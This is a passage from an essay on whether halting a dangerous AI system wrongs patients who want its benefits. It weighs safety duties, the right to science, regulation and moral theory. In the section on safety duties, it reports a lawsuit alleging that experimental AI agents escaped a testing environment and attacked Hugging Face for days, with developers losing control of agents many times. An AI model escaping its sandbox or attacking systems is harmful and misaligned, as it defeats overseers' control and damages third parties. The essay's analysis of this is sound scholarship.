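The FDA can also point to other patients. The Department of Justice argued that if people could get experimental drugs freely, too few would enrol in trials, where some patients receive a placebo. A company that could already sell a drug at a profit would also have less reason to pay for years of research into whether it works. These are serious drawbacks, and they may well justify the rules. But the future patients would lose the benefit of better evidence, and nobody would be putting them in danger as the surgeon endangers the man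 in the next bed. An FDA official who said they had a right to that evidence would have to explain who owed it to them, and people who claim a right to AI's benefits face the same difficulty.

A dangerous AI system puts people at risk who haven't agreed to it. The patient can accept a risk to herself, but she can't waive the claims of a schoolteacher in Jakarta or a newborn. Even if every sick person in the world consented, everyone else's claims would remain. The patients in *Abigail Alliance* could argue that the danger was theirs to accept, but she can't. Rogers defended people's freedom to decide for themselves "where one's own life is at stake".

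Bostrom's comparison with surgery hides this difference. In surgery, the person who might die on the table is also the person who might recover, and she decides whether to go ahead. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, because medicine would stop ageing. If p is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it now raises average life expectancy as long as

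(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any p below about 97 percent. Even if these numbers are right, a surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, however many years she would gain on average. People also differ in how much they stand to gain. An 80-year-old with heart failure has little to lose by an early launch, while her granddaughter might prefer to wait until the risk is lower.

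Bostrom asks when a launch would be best for people who are now alive, and makes no claim about rights. He says that an overall judgement would also have to count other important factors. Even in his model, delay is sometimes better than an immediate launch. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year as safety research advances, the best time to launch is about eight months away when the risk starts at 20 percent, and more than nine years away when it starts at 50 percent. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the two-year halt in the delay case would be too short.

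Opponents of a slowdown can fairly reply that people often impose risks on each other without consent. Driving puts pedestrians at risk, for example, and nobody could drive to work if they first needed every pedestrian's consent. So the lack of consent doesn't by itself show that the developer was not at liberty to release its system. It shows only that the patient's willingness to take the risk isn't enough to make the release permissible, though it might be enough for a drug.

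Some uses of AI are much more like the drug. If a patient asks a program to read her scan because there is no radiologist within a day's travel, and she knows that the program makes mistakes, she bears most of the risk. A regulator who forbids this for the patient's own good is in the FDA's position, and Rogers's objection applies fully.

### The harmless uses that a halt also stops

Halting a general AI system prevents dangerous uses, but it also prevents people from using it to design antibiotics or read scans. Matthew Barnett, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880, which would have held up most other technologies. He expects AI that can replace human labour to raise economic growth at least tenfold and eventually drive most innovation, so in his view stopping AI would be like stopping technology itself.

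This is mainly an argument about costs, and nobody has a claim against a regulator to an economy that grows ten times faster. But it is a problem for a regulator who justifies restrictions by the danger of the system. The argument from the supplier's liberty applies to each use separately. A developer that isn't free to sell its system to everyone may still be free to run it for a hospital, on its own guarded computers, if that endangers nobody. If the regulator blocks that use too, it can't justify the decision to the hospital's patients by pointing to what terrorists might do with the system.

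A regulator can sometimes answer that the beneficial and dangerous uses can't be separated. Suppose a train is carrying both medicine and unstable explosives towards a town. The railway isn't free to run the train, and whoever stops it doesn't wrong the people waiting for the medicine. But if the medicine is in the last wagon and the crew could uncouple it in ten minutes, an official who forbids this needs a further reason. An AI system may be like the first case if it could escape control or be stolen wherever it was run. If the danger comes from what members of the public might ask it to do, it is more like the second, because the developer could limit access to medical researchers.

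The regulator therefore has more to justify the more it forbids. To halt the release of one system, it needs evidence that the system would seriously endanger people who don't choose to use it. To deny researchers access as well, it needs evidence that even supervised access would be dangerous, or that it couldn't supervise reliably. A pause on all advanced AI, which Barnett has in mind, would require a good deal more, since it also stops developers whose systems nobody has shown to be dangerous. Defenders of a pause would have to argue that no one can tell dangerous systems from safe ones in advance, or that a narrower rule would fail because companies would evade it. States that have joined the Covenant already have to answer similar questions when they limit the right to science.

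As under the Covenant, a justification can go out of date. If tests six months into the two-year halt showed that the system could run safely in a hospital, the developer would from then on be free to offer it there, and the regulator might be wronging patients for the remaining eighteen months.

But that complaint also depends on the developer. A claim against obstruction protects help that somebody is willing to give, and the developer in the delay case wanted to release its system for general use. If the regulator had offered to allow supervised medical research and the developer had refused because it would earn too little or reveal too much to competitors, the regulator would not have blocked any help that the developer was both willing and free to give.

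## Who owes the duties to keep AI safe

A regulator who halts an AI system can justify the decision to the patient only by pointing to the people the system would endanger, so those people need claims of their own. Critics of a right to AI's benefits ask who owed the patient a cure. They should have to answer the same question about safety, because "a right to safe AI" also identifies a holder without specifying who owes her what. If nobody could say who violates that right when a system does damage, it would be a manifesto right too.

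### A duty that needs no assigning

A company that builds an AI system owes everyone a duty not to put them at risk of serious harm from that system. This duty binds every developer from the start, just as the duty not to trespass binds everyone, so no official has to decide which company must act. A company that can't make its system safe can always comply by not building or running it.

By choosing to build a system, a developer takes on the duty to keep it safe. That can take a lot of work, since the developer has to test the system, watch how it behaves and guard it against thieves. The work may look like supplying a service, but it is clear who owes it, just as a restaurant's owner is clearly responsible for keeping the kitchen clean, even if that means paying someone to do it.

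It was easy to identify whose AI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, in July 2026. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped a testing environment and attacked the company for about two and a half days. OpenAI found out days later, from Hugging Face. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit seems to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found. That may be true, but each laboratory would still have a duty to keep its own systems safe.

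It is harder to say how much danger is too much. Someone who points a revolver with one loaded chamber at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger wrongs her, even if the gun doesn't fire. Yet hardly anyone thinks that careful drivers wrong the pedestrians they put at slight risk. The legal theorist George Fletcher suggested in 1972 that people must accept the ordinary risks they all impose on each other, but can claim compensation for injuries from risks well beyond those. An advanced AI system imposes a risk in one direction only, since a schoolteacher in Jakarta, for example, creates no comparable danger for its developer.

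This leaves the exact limit vague, but we can know who has a duty without knowing exactly how much risk it allows. A critic might say that a duty without a definite limit has no definite violators, but some acts clearly exceed even a vague limit. Before there were speed limits, a man who drove at ninety past a school already wronged the children, and the limits settled the less obvious cases. If the testers in the delay case read the evidence correctly, releasing the system for general use would also be a clear violation.

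### From the right to life to a duty to regulate

People also need protection from developers who ignore their duty. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already requires states to provide that protection. They start from the right to life, which most states have accepted in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a different treaty from the one containing the right to science.

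They concede that this right doesn't bind companies. If a private developer's system killed people, the developer might have broken national law but would not have violated the victims' right to life under the treaty. The argument therefore depends on the state's duty to protect people's lives from others.

Courts and treaty bodies interpret that duty broadly. The European Court of Human Rights has applied it to natural disasters, so the threat need not come from a human being. The UN Human Rights Committee, which oversees the treaty, says a state must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats and can breach its duty even if nobody dies.

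Experts disagree about whether AI could destroy humanity, so Druzin and colleagues also rely on the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, states agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. In 2011, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked precaution to states' duty of due diligence, which it applied wherever there are "plausible indications of potential risks". Many AI researchers have given such indications, so Druzin and colleagues conclude that states must assess the danger and regulate developers. They draw the content of this duty from European cases about waste sites and reservoirs, in which states had to make rules for licensing, operating and supervising a dangerous activity.

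The precautionary principle is the weakest part of this derivation, as some of the sources in the article's own footnotes suggest. In 2006, a World Trade Organization panel found that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst thinks that in general international law it covers only the environment. The Human Rights Committee has explicitly endorsed it for environmental harm, and extending it to AI requires an analogy. The analogy is good, since waiting for proof makes even less sense for a system that might escape control than for a slowly warming climate, but a court could reject it.

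The case law on distant threats is also of limited help. Druzin and colleagues cite a complaint against Australia in which the Human Rights Committee considered the danger that rising seas would pose to islanders in 10 to 15 years. The Committee did not reject the complaint just because the danger was distant, but it found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. A government could likewise argue, until quite late, that it still has time to protect people from AI.

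Lawyers also disagree about whether precaution requires states to act or only permits them to. James Crawford, later a judge of the International Court of Justice, thought it could be read as justifying regulation in the absence of clear evidence. If precaution does only that, the regulator in the delay case was entitled to order the halt, but would not have broken any duty by letting the system go ahead. Permission is enough for the regulator to answer the patient, but it does not support the public's claim that the state owes it protection.

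Some critics reject precaution altogether. The law professor John McGinnis argues that AI's benefits are certain and its existential dangers speculative. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has complained that a strong precautionary principle forbids both regulation and inaction, since both carry risks. The patient could make a similar complaint, because her death is irreversible too. The Human Rights Committee lists diseases such as AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria among the threats to life that states should address. Druzin and colleagues answer that Sunstein himself accepts precaution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. This reply is fair when the danger is human extinction, but weaker for smaller dangers that regulators can estimate.

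If the derivation works, a state with no rules for dangerous AI violates the right to life. A state with weak rules is much harder to accuse, because courts leave states some choice of means and Druzin and colleagues don't say what form regulation should take. They describe a second-order duty on the state to make sure developers carry out their own duties.

Of the two largest AI powers, the United States has ratified the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights but not the one containing the right to science, while China has done the reverse. Under the treaties, then, people's claim to protection from AI is stronger than their claim to its benefits when the AI is American, and weaker when it is Chinese. Druzin and colleagues would add that the right to life is also customary law and so binds both countries.

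They also hold that a state must address threats that cross its borders, citing a 2017 opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights on environmental damage. On this view, foreigners have a stronger claim to protection from a country's AI than to its benefits, because a government with power over an AI laboratory controls the source of the danger to people abroad but not the cause of a foreign patient's disease. However, the United States has long denied that its duties under the treaty extend beyond its territory, and neither it nor China allows individuals to complain to the Human Rights Committee.

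### Protection from harm under the right to science

Opponents of a slowdown who rely on the right to science have to accept that it also supports safety duties. *Look before you leap* (2023) argues that the right includes protection against the harmful effects of science, partly because the treaty refers to enjoying the "benefits" of scientific progress, so its drafters presumably didn't mean to protect dangerous research. That inference is shaky, since a right to enjoy the benefits of something doesn't obviously include protection from its harms.

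Two UN documents offer better support. A 1975 declaration, though not binding, called on states to protect people from the misuse of science and technology. In its 2020 comment on the right to science, the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights endorsed the precautionary principle. Under that principle, states should act against unacceptable harm, such as harm that threatens life or is serious and effectively irreversible, even without full scientific certainty. But the Committee warned that precaution should not hinder beneficial progress, and said the public should know about the risks and take part in controversial decisions. It also told states to require companies by law, especially big technology companies, to check how their work affects human rights. The state therefore has the treaty duty and must pass part of it on to companies by law.

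So the same right gives a citizen two claims against her government. The government must not restrict research without good reason, and it must protect her from dangerous research. A patient and her healthy neighbour each have both claims.

*Look before you leap* also considers what a state owes people before anyone knows whether a technology is harmful. The law contains no separate duty to anticipate harm, but the article derives one from the duty to prevent harm, the precautionary principle and due diligence. Any anticipatory measure would still have to be necessary and proportionate. In practice, a government that employed nobody able to test advanced AI would struggle to defend itself after an accident by saying it had not known of the risk.

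Individuals also have some responsibility for keeping AI safe. Under a recommendation UNESCO adopted in 2017, researchers may withdraw from projects that undermine human welfare if their conscience so dictates, and they have a "right and responsibility" to report their concerns. An engineer who sees that a test environment is leaking therefore has some responsibility of her own, though the recommendation is not binding.

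### Harms from many hands

Elizabeth Ashford's *The Inadequacy of our Traditional Conception of the Duties* challenges the contrast between refraining from endangering people, which all developers can do at once, and helping them, which has to be assigned to somebody. On the traditional view, human rights mainly prohibit specific kinds of action, such as torture. But many of today's worst harms come from complex causal chains that involve a huge number of people. Often nobody can single out any of them as responsible for serious harm to a particular victim, so on this view the victim has no human rights claim, however badly she suffers.

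Ashford thinks this shows that the traditional view is wrong. Institutions may have to specify and allocate duties not to harm people, just as they do with duties to help. She holds that rights not to be harmed and rights to be helped are equally genuine before the institutions exist, and that reforming the institutions is a demand of justice because of these rights.

Her argument applies to AI. Imagine that a hospital's computers fail during an attack and several patients die. The attacker used a model that one company had published. A second company had removed the model's safeguards so that security researchers could study it, and a third rented him the computers to run it. Each company had served thousands of harmless customers in the same way. The families can accuse the attacker if anyone finds him, but it is unclear which companies, if any, wronged the patients.

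The same difficulty arises when several developers each create a small risk. Suppose people should not have to face more than a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe each year, and ten companies each run a system with an independent 0.3 percent chance of causing one. Each company can say that it is well below the limit. But the chance that at least one system causes a catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 0.003)^10 ≈ 0.03

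or about 3 percent, three times the limit. Somebody has to divide the permitted risk among the companies, and until then nobody can say which of them has exceeded its share. This is an allocation problem about safety. Competition makes it worse, because each company can argue that if it stopped alone, its rivals would carry on and people would be hardly any safer.

Critics who say that the patient has no right to a cure because nobody has been assigned to supply it may therefore also have to say that the hospital families had no right against harms like theirs. If they accept Ashford's view instead, they can defend the families, but they must then take seriously the idea that the patient's right is also genuine and calls for institutions to give it effect. They could still deny that anyone in particular violated her right.

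Ashford's argument doesn't remove one difference between keeping AI safe and providing its benefits. The ten companies could remove nearly all of the risk today by shutting their systems down, without waiting for an institution, whereas ten laboratories can't guarantee a cure today however hard they try. A shutdown may be more than anyone can reasonably demand, which is why somebody has to divide the permitted risk. The number of developers also matters. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced systems, and a single developer was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Ashford's objection applies with more force to models that millions of people can download and change.

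### What laws and pledges had assigned by December 2026

Lawmakers have started to assign safety duties for advanced AI. The table compares the European Union's rules for the most capable general-purpose models, California's 2025 frontier AI law, and the White House's September 2026 accord with AI companies.

| Rules | Who has the duty | What they must do | Who enforces it | Can an endangered person sue under it? |
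|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, on general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Companies that put such models on the EU market | Test the models, reduce systemic risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents | The European Commission, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No, though approved consumer groups can bring some collective actions |
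| California's frontier AI law | Developers of the largest models, with the heaviest duties on those earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and report critical incidents to the state | The state attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No, though employees can sue if their employer punishes them for reporting serious dangers |
| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 | Nobody | No |

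The EU rules come closest to a general safety duty, but the AI Act mostly exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the July attack happened during testing. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about such incidents, and that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies. But people whose computers an AI agent breaks into suffer the same harm whether or not the developer has started selling the agent.

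California nearly adopted a more direct duty in a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing critical harm, and to be able to shut them down. The law he signed a year later mainly requires the largest developers to write a safety plan, publish it and follow it. These developers therefore decide much of what the law requires of them, and a company with a cautious plan must do more than one with a lax plan. The law does help the public and the attorney general see what each company has committed to.

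The White House Accord is weaker. It is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It had no deadlines until 3 December, and missing them still carries no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). An auditor ordinarily owes its duties to the client that hired it, so the public would have no claim to see the results of even a careful audit unless the company or the government promised to publish them.

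If Druzin and colleagues are right about the right to life, such a pledge probably isn't enough, because a state needs laws and agencies that effectively deter threats to life. The administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, and the vice president praised this approach when the Accord came out, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration has also considered making the commitments binding.

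### Who can go to court

None of the three sets of rules lets an endangered person sue a developer for breaking them. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued under an older law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. The groups want a San Francisco judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They argue that several of the companies' practices are unlawful, including building AI that improves itself and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. They also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, the legal term for a harm to the health or comfort of the community. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling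 by 13 November.

The nonprofits easily named the alleged violators, and they quote the companies' own leaders on the dangers. They may find it harder to show that they are entitled to sue. Californians could once sue under the unfair competition law on behalf of the general public, but since 2004 a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice. The state's supreme court decided in 2023 that an organisation can qualify if it had to spend staff time countering the practice. A nonprofit may therefore be able to sue over the staff time it has spent responding to AI, even though its main concern is that AI might kill everyone.

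California's rule on public nuisance is even less helpful, because a private person can sue only if the nuisance injures her in some special way. A danger that threatens everyone equally injures nobody specially, so a company that endangers the world may face fewer private plaintiffs than one that endangers a single street. Courts have such rules to prevent millions of people from bringing the same case. The patient faced a similar obstacle with OpenAI's charitable mission. In both cases, a person who lacks standing may still have been wronged, unless the will theory of rights is correct.

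A public official can sue without having suffered a special injury. Four days after the nonprofits sued, Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, under the same unfair competition law and the law of nuisance. He wants the court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Bonta also enforces OpenAI's charitable promises, so he can hold the company to both its mission and its safety duties. But neither the patient nor anyone the company endangers can normally make him act.

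People injured in an AI disaster could sue for damages under ordinary accident law, but if the disaster were large enough, the company responsible couldn't pay. The nonprofits' complaint cites Anthropic's statement to investors that a catastrophic AI incident might do more damage than the whole insurance industry could cover. The right to sue gives people little protection in that case, so they need someone who can enforce the safety duty beforehand.

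Several states are trying to do that. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and in October eight other states sought an order against self-improving models unless the company could ensure that they share human values. After Florida's filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Florida's request was still pending in mid-November.

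Some AI users have sued for the opposite reason. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that users in Florida and California accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down. These users can identify a duty and who owes it. Competitors must not conspire to restrict what they sell, and American antitrust law lets injured customers sue for three times their losses. A win would show that a slowdown can wrong people who wanted faster AI. But the duty forbids only the agreement, so each company could still slow down on its own. A patient who had never been a customer would probably have no claim.

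## Whether a claim with no duty-bearer can outweigh a safety duty

In the delay case, members of the public can name a party that owed them safety, but the patient can't name anyone who owed her a cure. This difference doesn't mean that the public's right automatically beats hers, as defenders of the halt might conclude. Her death is as bad as anyone else's, and people often have good reason to help someone they owe nothing.

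### When two rights conflict

In his 1989 article *Rights in Conflict*, Waldron explained that two rights conflict when nobody could carry out all the duties they impose. If a ferry company sells its last cabin to two passengers, each has a right to it, and the company has to break its promise to one of them. If the company sells the cabin only once, and a passenger who bought just a seat falls ill and badly needs a bed, the captain has a hard choice. But the two passengers' rights don't conflict, because only one passenger has a right to the cabin.

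A right that binds nobody imposes no duty that could conflict with a safety duty. If the patient's right to a cure is a manifesto right, she is like the passenger who bought only a seat. Even if her right produces waves of duty, most of them don't conflict with the halt. Her government could fund research on her disease and train doctors while the AI system remained unreleased. Only a duty to release the system, or to let the developer release it, would conflict with a duty to protect the public from it.

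Some philosophers define conflict more broadly, so that one party's duty can also conflict with another party's permission. The regulator's duty to stop a dangerous system might then conflict with a permission to release it. But that permission would belong to the developer, so the conflict still wouldn't involve any right held by the patient.

Other conflicts are only apparent. In *Conflicts of Rights*, Kamm (2001) describes someone who kills an attacker to stop him from cutting off her leg. Kamm calls this a pseudo-conflict because the attacker, by becoming a threat, has weakened his own right not to be killed. A developer that endangers the public may have weakened its right to trade in the same way. But the patient threatens nobody, so any claim she has keeps its full strength.

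Preda (2015), in *Are There Any Conflicts of Rights?*, denies that rights to goods conflict with rights against interference. In Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, Jean Valjean steals bread for hungry children. Preda's example replaces the children with a stranger. If the stranger has a general right to food, everyone has the matching duty, including the baker. Making the baker give up a loaf then only enforces his duty and infringes none of his rights.

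Opponents of a slowdown could apply the same argument to the public. If everyone has a duty to help the sick, perhaps nobody has a right to be spared the risks of helping them. But accepting a risk of death is very different from giving up a loaf. You can believe that a schoolteacher should pay taxes for medical research without believing that she must let a company endanger her life. Preda also assumes that general rights to goods exist and doesn't claim to show that they do.

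### Giving assigned duties priority

Under one simple rule, people would have to carry out the duties they have before considering claims that bind nobody. The captain would give the cabin to the passenger who paid for it and leave the sick passenger in her seat. Officials could apply this rule without deciding how much anyone's life is worth, and the people they protect could rely on it. The rule also reflects a real difference between a regulator breaking her duty to someone, which wrongs that person, and leaving an unassigned claim unmet, which may wrong no one.

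But the rule is too rigid. Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, imagines that you have promised to meet a friend for lunch when an elderly relative urgently needs help. Heuer thinks your relative's need may defeat your promise even if you have no duty to help her. Regulators have minor duties too. If an agency has to publish a report by Friday, but its staff could save a hundred lives by spending the week on something else, the agency should delay the report.

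The rule would also reward neglect. A government that had failed in its second-order duty to make someone responsible for rare diseases could say that these patients' claims always came last because nobody had a duty to meet them.

A more plausible rule would give priority only to duties that protect people from death or serious injury. That would cover the halt, but the priority would then depend on how serious the danger is, and the patient is in mortal danger too. Anyone who defends this rule has to explain why endangering people is worse than leaving them to die of a disease. Many people believe it is, but the fact that one duty has a bearer doesn't alone explain why.

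### Considerations that a duty rules out

Raz had a different account of how duties affect decisions. As Heuer explains it, a duty combines a reason to do something with an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. A duty doesn't have to be an especially weighty reason. If you've promised to meet a friend for lunch, you shouldn't break the promise because you're a bit tired or your neighbour is having a nice brunch. The promise rules out those reasons even if they're good ones that together outweigh the reasons to go, but it doesn't rule out your relative's emergency.

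A safety duty would rule out some reasons for releasing an AI system. The developer shouldn't endanger people for profit, however large, and the regulator shouldn't allow it in order to please a minister. It is much less clear that the duty rules out saving patients' lives as a reason for release. The captain should ignore a bribe for the cabin, but he shouldn't ignore the sick passenger in the same way.

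Raz's view of authority suggests when a regulator may disregard patients' interests. He thought that people subject to a legitimate authority shouldn't act on reasons that the authority has already taken into account. Suppose a legislature considers how delays would harm patients, sets a limit on acceptable risk, and tells the regulator to apply it. If she then approves a system above the limit for the patients' sake, she counts their interests twice. But if the legislature never considered patients, she can't justify ignoring them this way. A state that has joined the Covenant must show that any limit on the right to science is proportionate, so somebody has to consider patients at some stage.

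A reason also still exists when a duty excludes it from a decision. In one of Heuer's examples, a parent has promised to choose a school purely in the child's interests, and the best school is expensive and far away. The parent should choose it, but the fees and the long commute are still burdens. Similarly, a regulator who rightly disregards patients' losses when deciding whether a system is safe enough still has a reason to reduce them, for instance by testing the system faster.

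Heuer finds a gap in Raz's account. A doctor who forgets one of the tests she has a duty to carry out before surgery breaks that duty, but she doesn't act on an excluded reason, because someone who forgets isn't acting on any reason. A regulator that halted an AI system and then forgot to test it would be in the same position. Heuer's solution is that people with duties ought to act on the balance of the reasons their duties don't exclude.

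Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, argues that we never need exclusionary reasons when deciding what to do. If Himma is right, we could treat a safety duty as just a very weighty reason, which saving enough lives might outweigh. If Raz is right, his account helps the public more than the patient, because the public's claims come with a duty that can exclude other reasons, whereas an unassigned claim to a cure comes with no duty and so excludes nothing. The patient's claim is still an ordinary reason, and perhaps a strong one.

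### Counting lives

Perhaps the regulator should weigh everything that matters, whether or not anyone has a duty. The patients' lives would then count even if the patients have no right to a cure. The charge that slowing AI violates rights would matter only if having that right made their lives count for more.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a two-year halt leads to L = 100,000 deaths because cures arrive later, and prevents D = 150,000 expected deaths. Expected deaths are the number of deaths multiplied by their probability, so D could come from a 1 percent chance of an accident that would kill 15 million people. If every death counts equally, the regulator should order the halt, because D is larger than L.

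Now suppose that the patients' right gives each of their deaths an extra weight of w. The regulator should then order the halt only if

D > (1 + w) × L

With these figures, the verdict changes at w = 0.5.

| Extra weight for patients (w) | Deaths a halt must avert to justify 100,000 lost lives | Verdict if the halt averts 150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | More than 100,000 | Halt |
| 0.2 | More than 120,000 | Halt |
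| 0.5 | More than 150,000 | Exactly balanced |
| 1 | More than 200,000 | Release |

The patients' right therefore affects the decision only if D lies between L and (1 + w)L. If D is smaller than L, the regulator should allow the release whether or not the patients have a right, and if D is larger than (1 + w)L, she should order the halt either way.

When w is 0.2, the right changes the verdict only if the halt averts between 100,000 and 120,000 deaths, and nobody can estimate the danger from a new AI system that precisely. If the chance of the accident is 0.5 percent instead of 1 percent, D falls to 75,000, and release is better even if the patients have no right. If the chance is 2 percent, D rises to 300,000, and w would have to be more than 2 to change the verdict. So knowing how likely the accident is would usually be more useful than knowing whether the patients have a right.

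The public has rights as well. If safety claims receive the same extra weight, the condition becomes

(1 + w) × D > (1 + w) × L

and the weights cancel, leaving D > L. Opponents of the halt therefore need a reason to give the patients' claims *more* extra weight than the public's, which is hard to find if nobody owes the patients a cure.

Someone who gives extra weight only to the public has a problem too. If each death from an accident counts 1.5 times as much as a death resulting from a halt, then a halt that leads to 100,000 deaths is justified as long as it prevents about 67,000. People who think that killing is much worse than letting die may accept this, but others will find it hard to defend a halt that results in more deaths than it prevents.

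Thomson (1990) argues that nobody has a claim to be saved. A surgeon can save a patient called Alfred only by taking the heart of a healthy young man, who refuses to give it. Thomson holds that the strength of a claim depends on how bad it is for its holder if others don't honour it. Alfred and the young man would each lose his life, so if Alfred had a claim to be saved, it would be as strong as the young man's claim not to be killed, and the surgeon could fairly toss a coin between them. But the surgeon obviously may not do that, so Alfred has no such claim.

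Thomson thinks it would be monstrous not to throw a life preserver to a drowning child if you have one to hand, and that the child's need explains why, whether or not the child has a claim to be saved.

A critic can avoid her conclusion by denying that a claim's strength depends only on how much its holder stands to lose. Perhaps Alfred has a claim to be saved, but a weaker one than the young man's claim not to be killed. That view would still give the public's claims more weight relative to the patients', at least if releasing a dangerous system is more like killing than like failing to save.

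### Infringing a claim without violating it

Thomson also explains how a need without a right can override a right. In her terms, you *infringe* someone's claim if you don't give him what he has a claim to, and you *violate* it only if you also ought to have given it to him. If you kick a man in the shin to save four lives, you infringe his claim not to be kicked, but you probably don't violate it. The kick can be permissible even if the four people have no claim to be saved.

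On Thomson's view, a claim with no duty-bearer can outweigh a safety duty if the danger is slight and the need is great. For example, a hospital might be justified in using an AI system that very occasionally causes a brief power cut next door.

The distinction also makes the charge against the regulator harder to prove. Perhaps the halt did infringe the patient's claim, because she had a claim against obstruction and the developer was at liberty to release the system. Her defenders would still have to show that the halt was unjustified before calling it a violation.

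The good that comes of infringing a claim has to be large compared with the strength of the claim, and Thomson adds other conditions. You may not kick the man if you could save the four people without infringing anyone's claims. If supervised access for medical researchers would help patients nearly as much as a general release, and would endanger nobody, the patients' need doesn't justify the general release. You should also ask the man's permission first if there is time, and make up for his losses afterwards. A developer can't ask everyone on earth for permission, and it couldn't compensate people its system killed.

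A chance of a cure can count as a benefit. Thomson thinks you may kick the man if this will very probably save someone's life, even if that person turns out to die anyway. She calls such a chance an "advantage" and measures it as the increase in probability multiplied by how good the outcome would be. The patient's defenders therefore don't have to prove that the system would have cured the patient, but a small chance of a cure justifies much less than a large one.

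Thomson also suggests that small benefits to many people can't add up to a justification for infringing a claim. At least one person must gain enough to justify the infringement even if nobody else gained. For example, nobody may kill one person to spare billions of others a headache. She even thinks that nobody may kill one person to save others, no matter how many, but she knows this is controversial and doesn't rely on it. If she is right about small benefits, using AI to make people slightly richer can't justify endangering others, however many people gain, but using it to cure people still might.

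Comparing people one at a time could favour release even when a halt would save more lives. Suppose that the 100,000 patients who would die because of the halt come from a group of 10 million with serious diseases. The halt then raises each member's risk of death by 1 in 100. The 150,000 expected deaths from an accident, shared among eight billion people, give each person a risk of about 1 in 53,000, so each patient has far more at stake than any other member of the public.

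But this comparison makes the accident look milder than it is. If the accident happens, it kills 15 million people, each of whom loses as much as any patient. Also, Thomson's suggestion about numbers concerns the benefits of infringing a claim. When equally strong claims conflict, she thinks we should presumably infringe as few as possible, so she does count the people whose claims are at stake. She doesn't believe a theory of rights can provide an exact formula for such decisions.

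Preda thinks Thomson's position seems inconsistent, because Thomson says we may not infringe claims merely to promote value but then lets us infringe them when enough good would come of it. This seems a little harsh, since claims still make a difference if it takes much more good to override them than to justify an ordinary choice.

### The case for speed without rights

Opponents of a slowdown can avoid these difficulties by leaving rights out, as Bostrom does in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He doesn't count people who might be born later and sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds. In his simplest model, if the risk that superintelligence kills everyone is below about 97 percent, launching it now is better than never launching it.

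The general version of this test also allows for how good people's years would be. Launching now passes it as long as the probability p of a catastrophe satisfies

p < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ measure the quality of life before and after.

The threshold is as high as 97 percent mostly because Bostrom assumes an enormous increase in lifespan. If people had 40 years left without superintelligence and only 60 with it, the threshold would fall to 33 percent. The system in the delay case might help cure some diseases, but nobody expects it to end ageing. If it added six months to the average life, the same formula would put the threshold at about 1.2 percent. So opponents of a slowdown can't use the 97 percent figure to defend the release of an ordinary AI system.

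Bostrom doesn't treat the figure as a case for launching superintelligence immediately either, because the choice is usually about when to launch. In his basic timing model, waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as the drop in risk is expected to save more people than die during the wait who would have survived a launch.

Bostrom's model probably overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. It uses a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, which follows from an average of 40 years left to live. But he also says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or less than 1 percent of the world's population. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but a regulator deciding on a two-year halt should use the lower figure.

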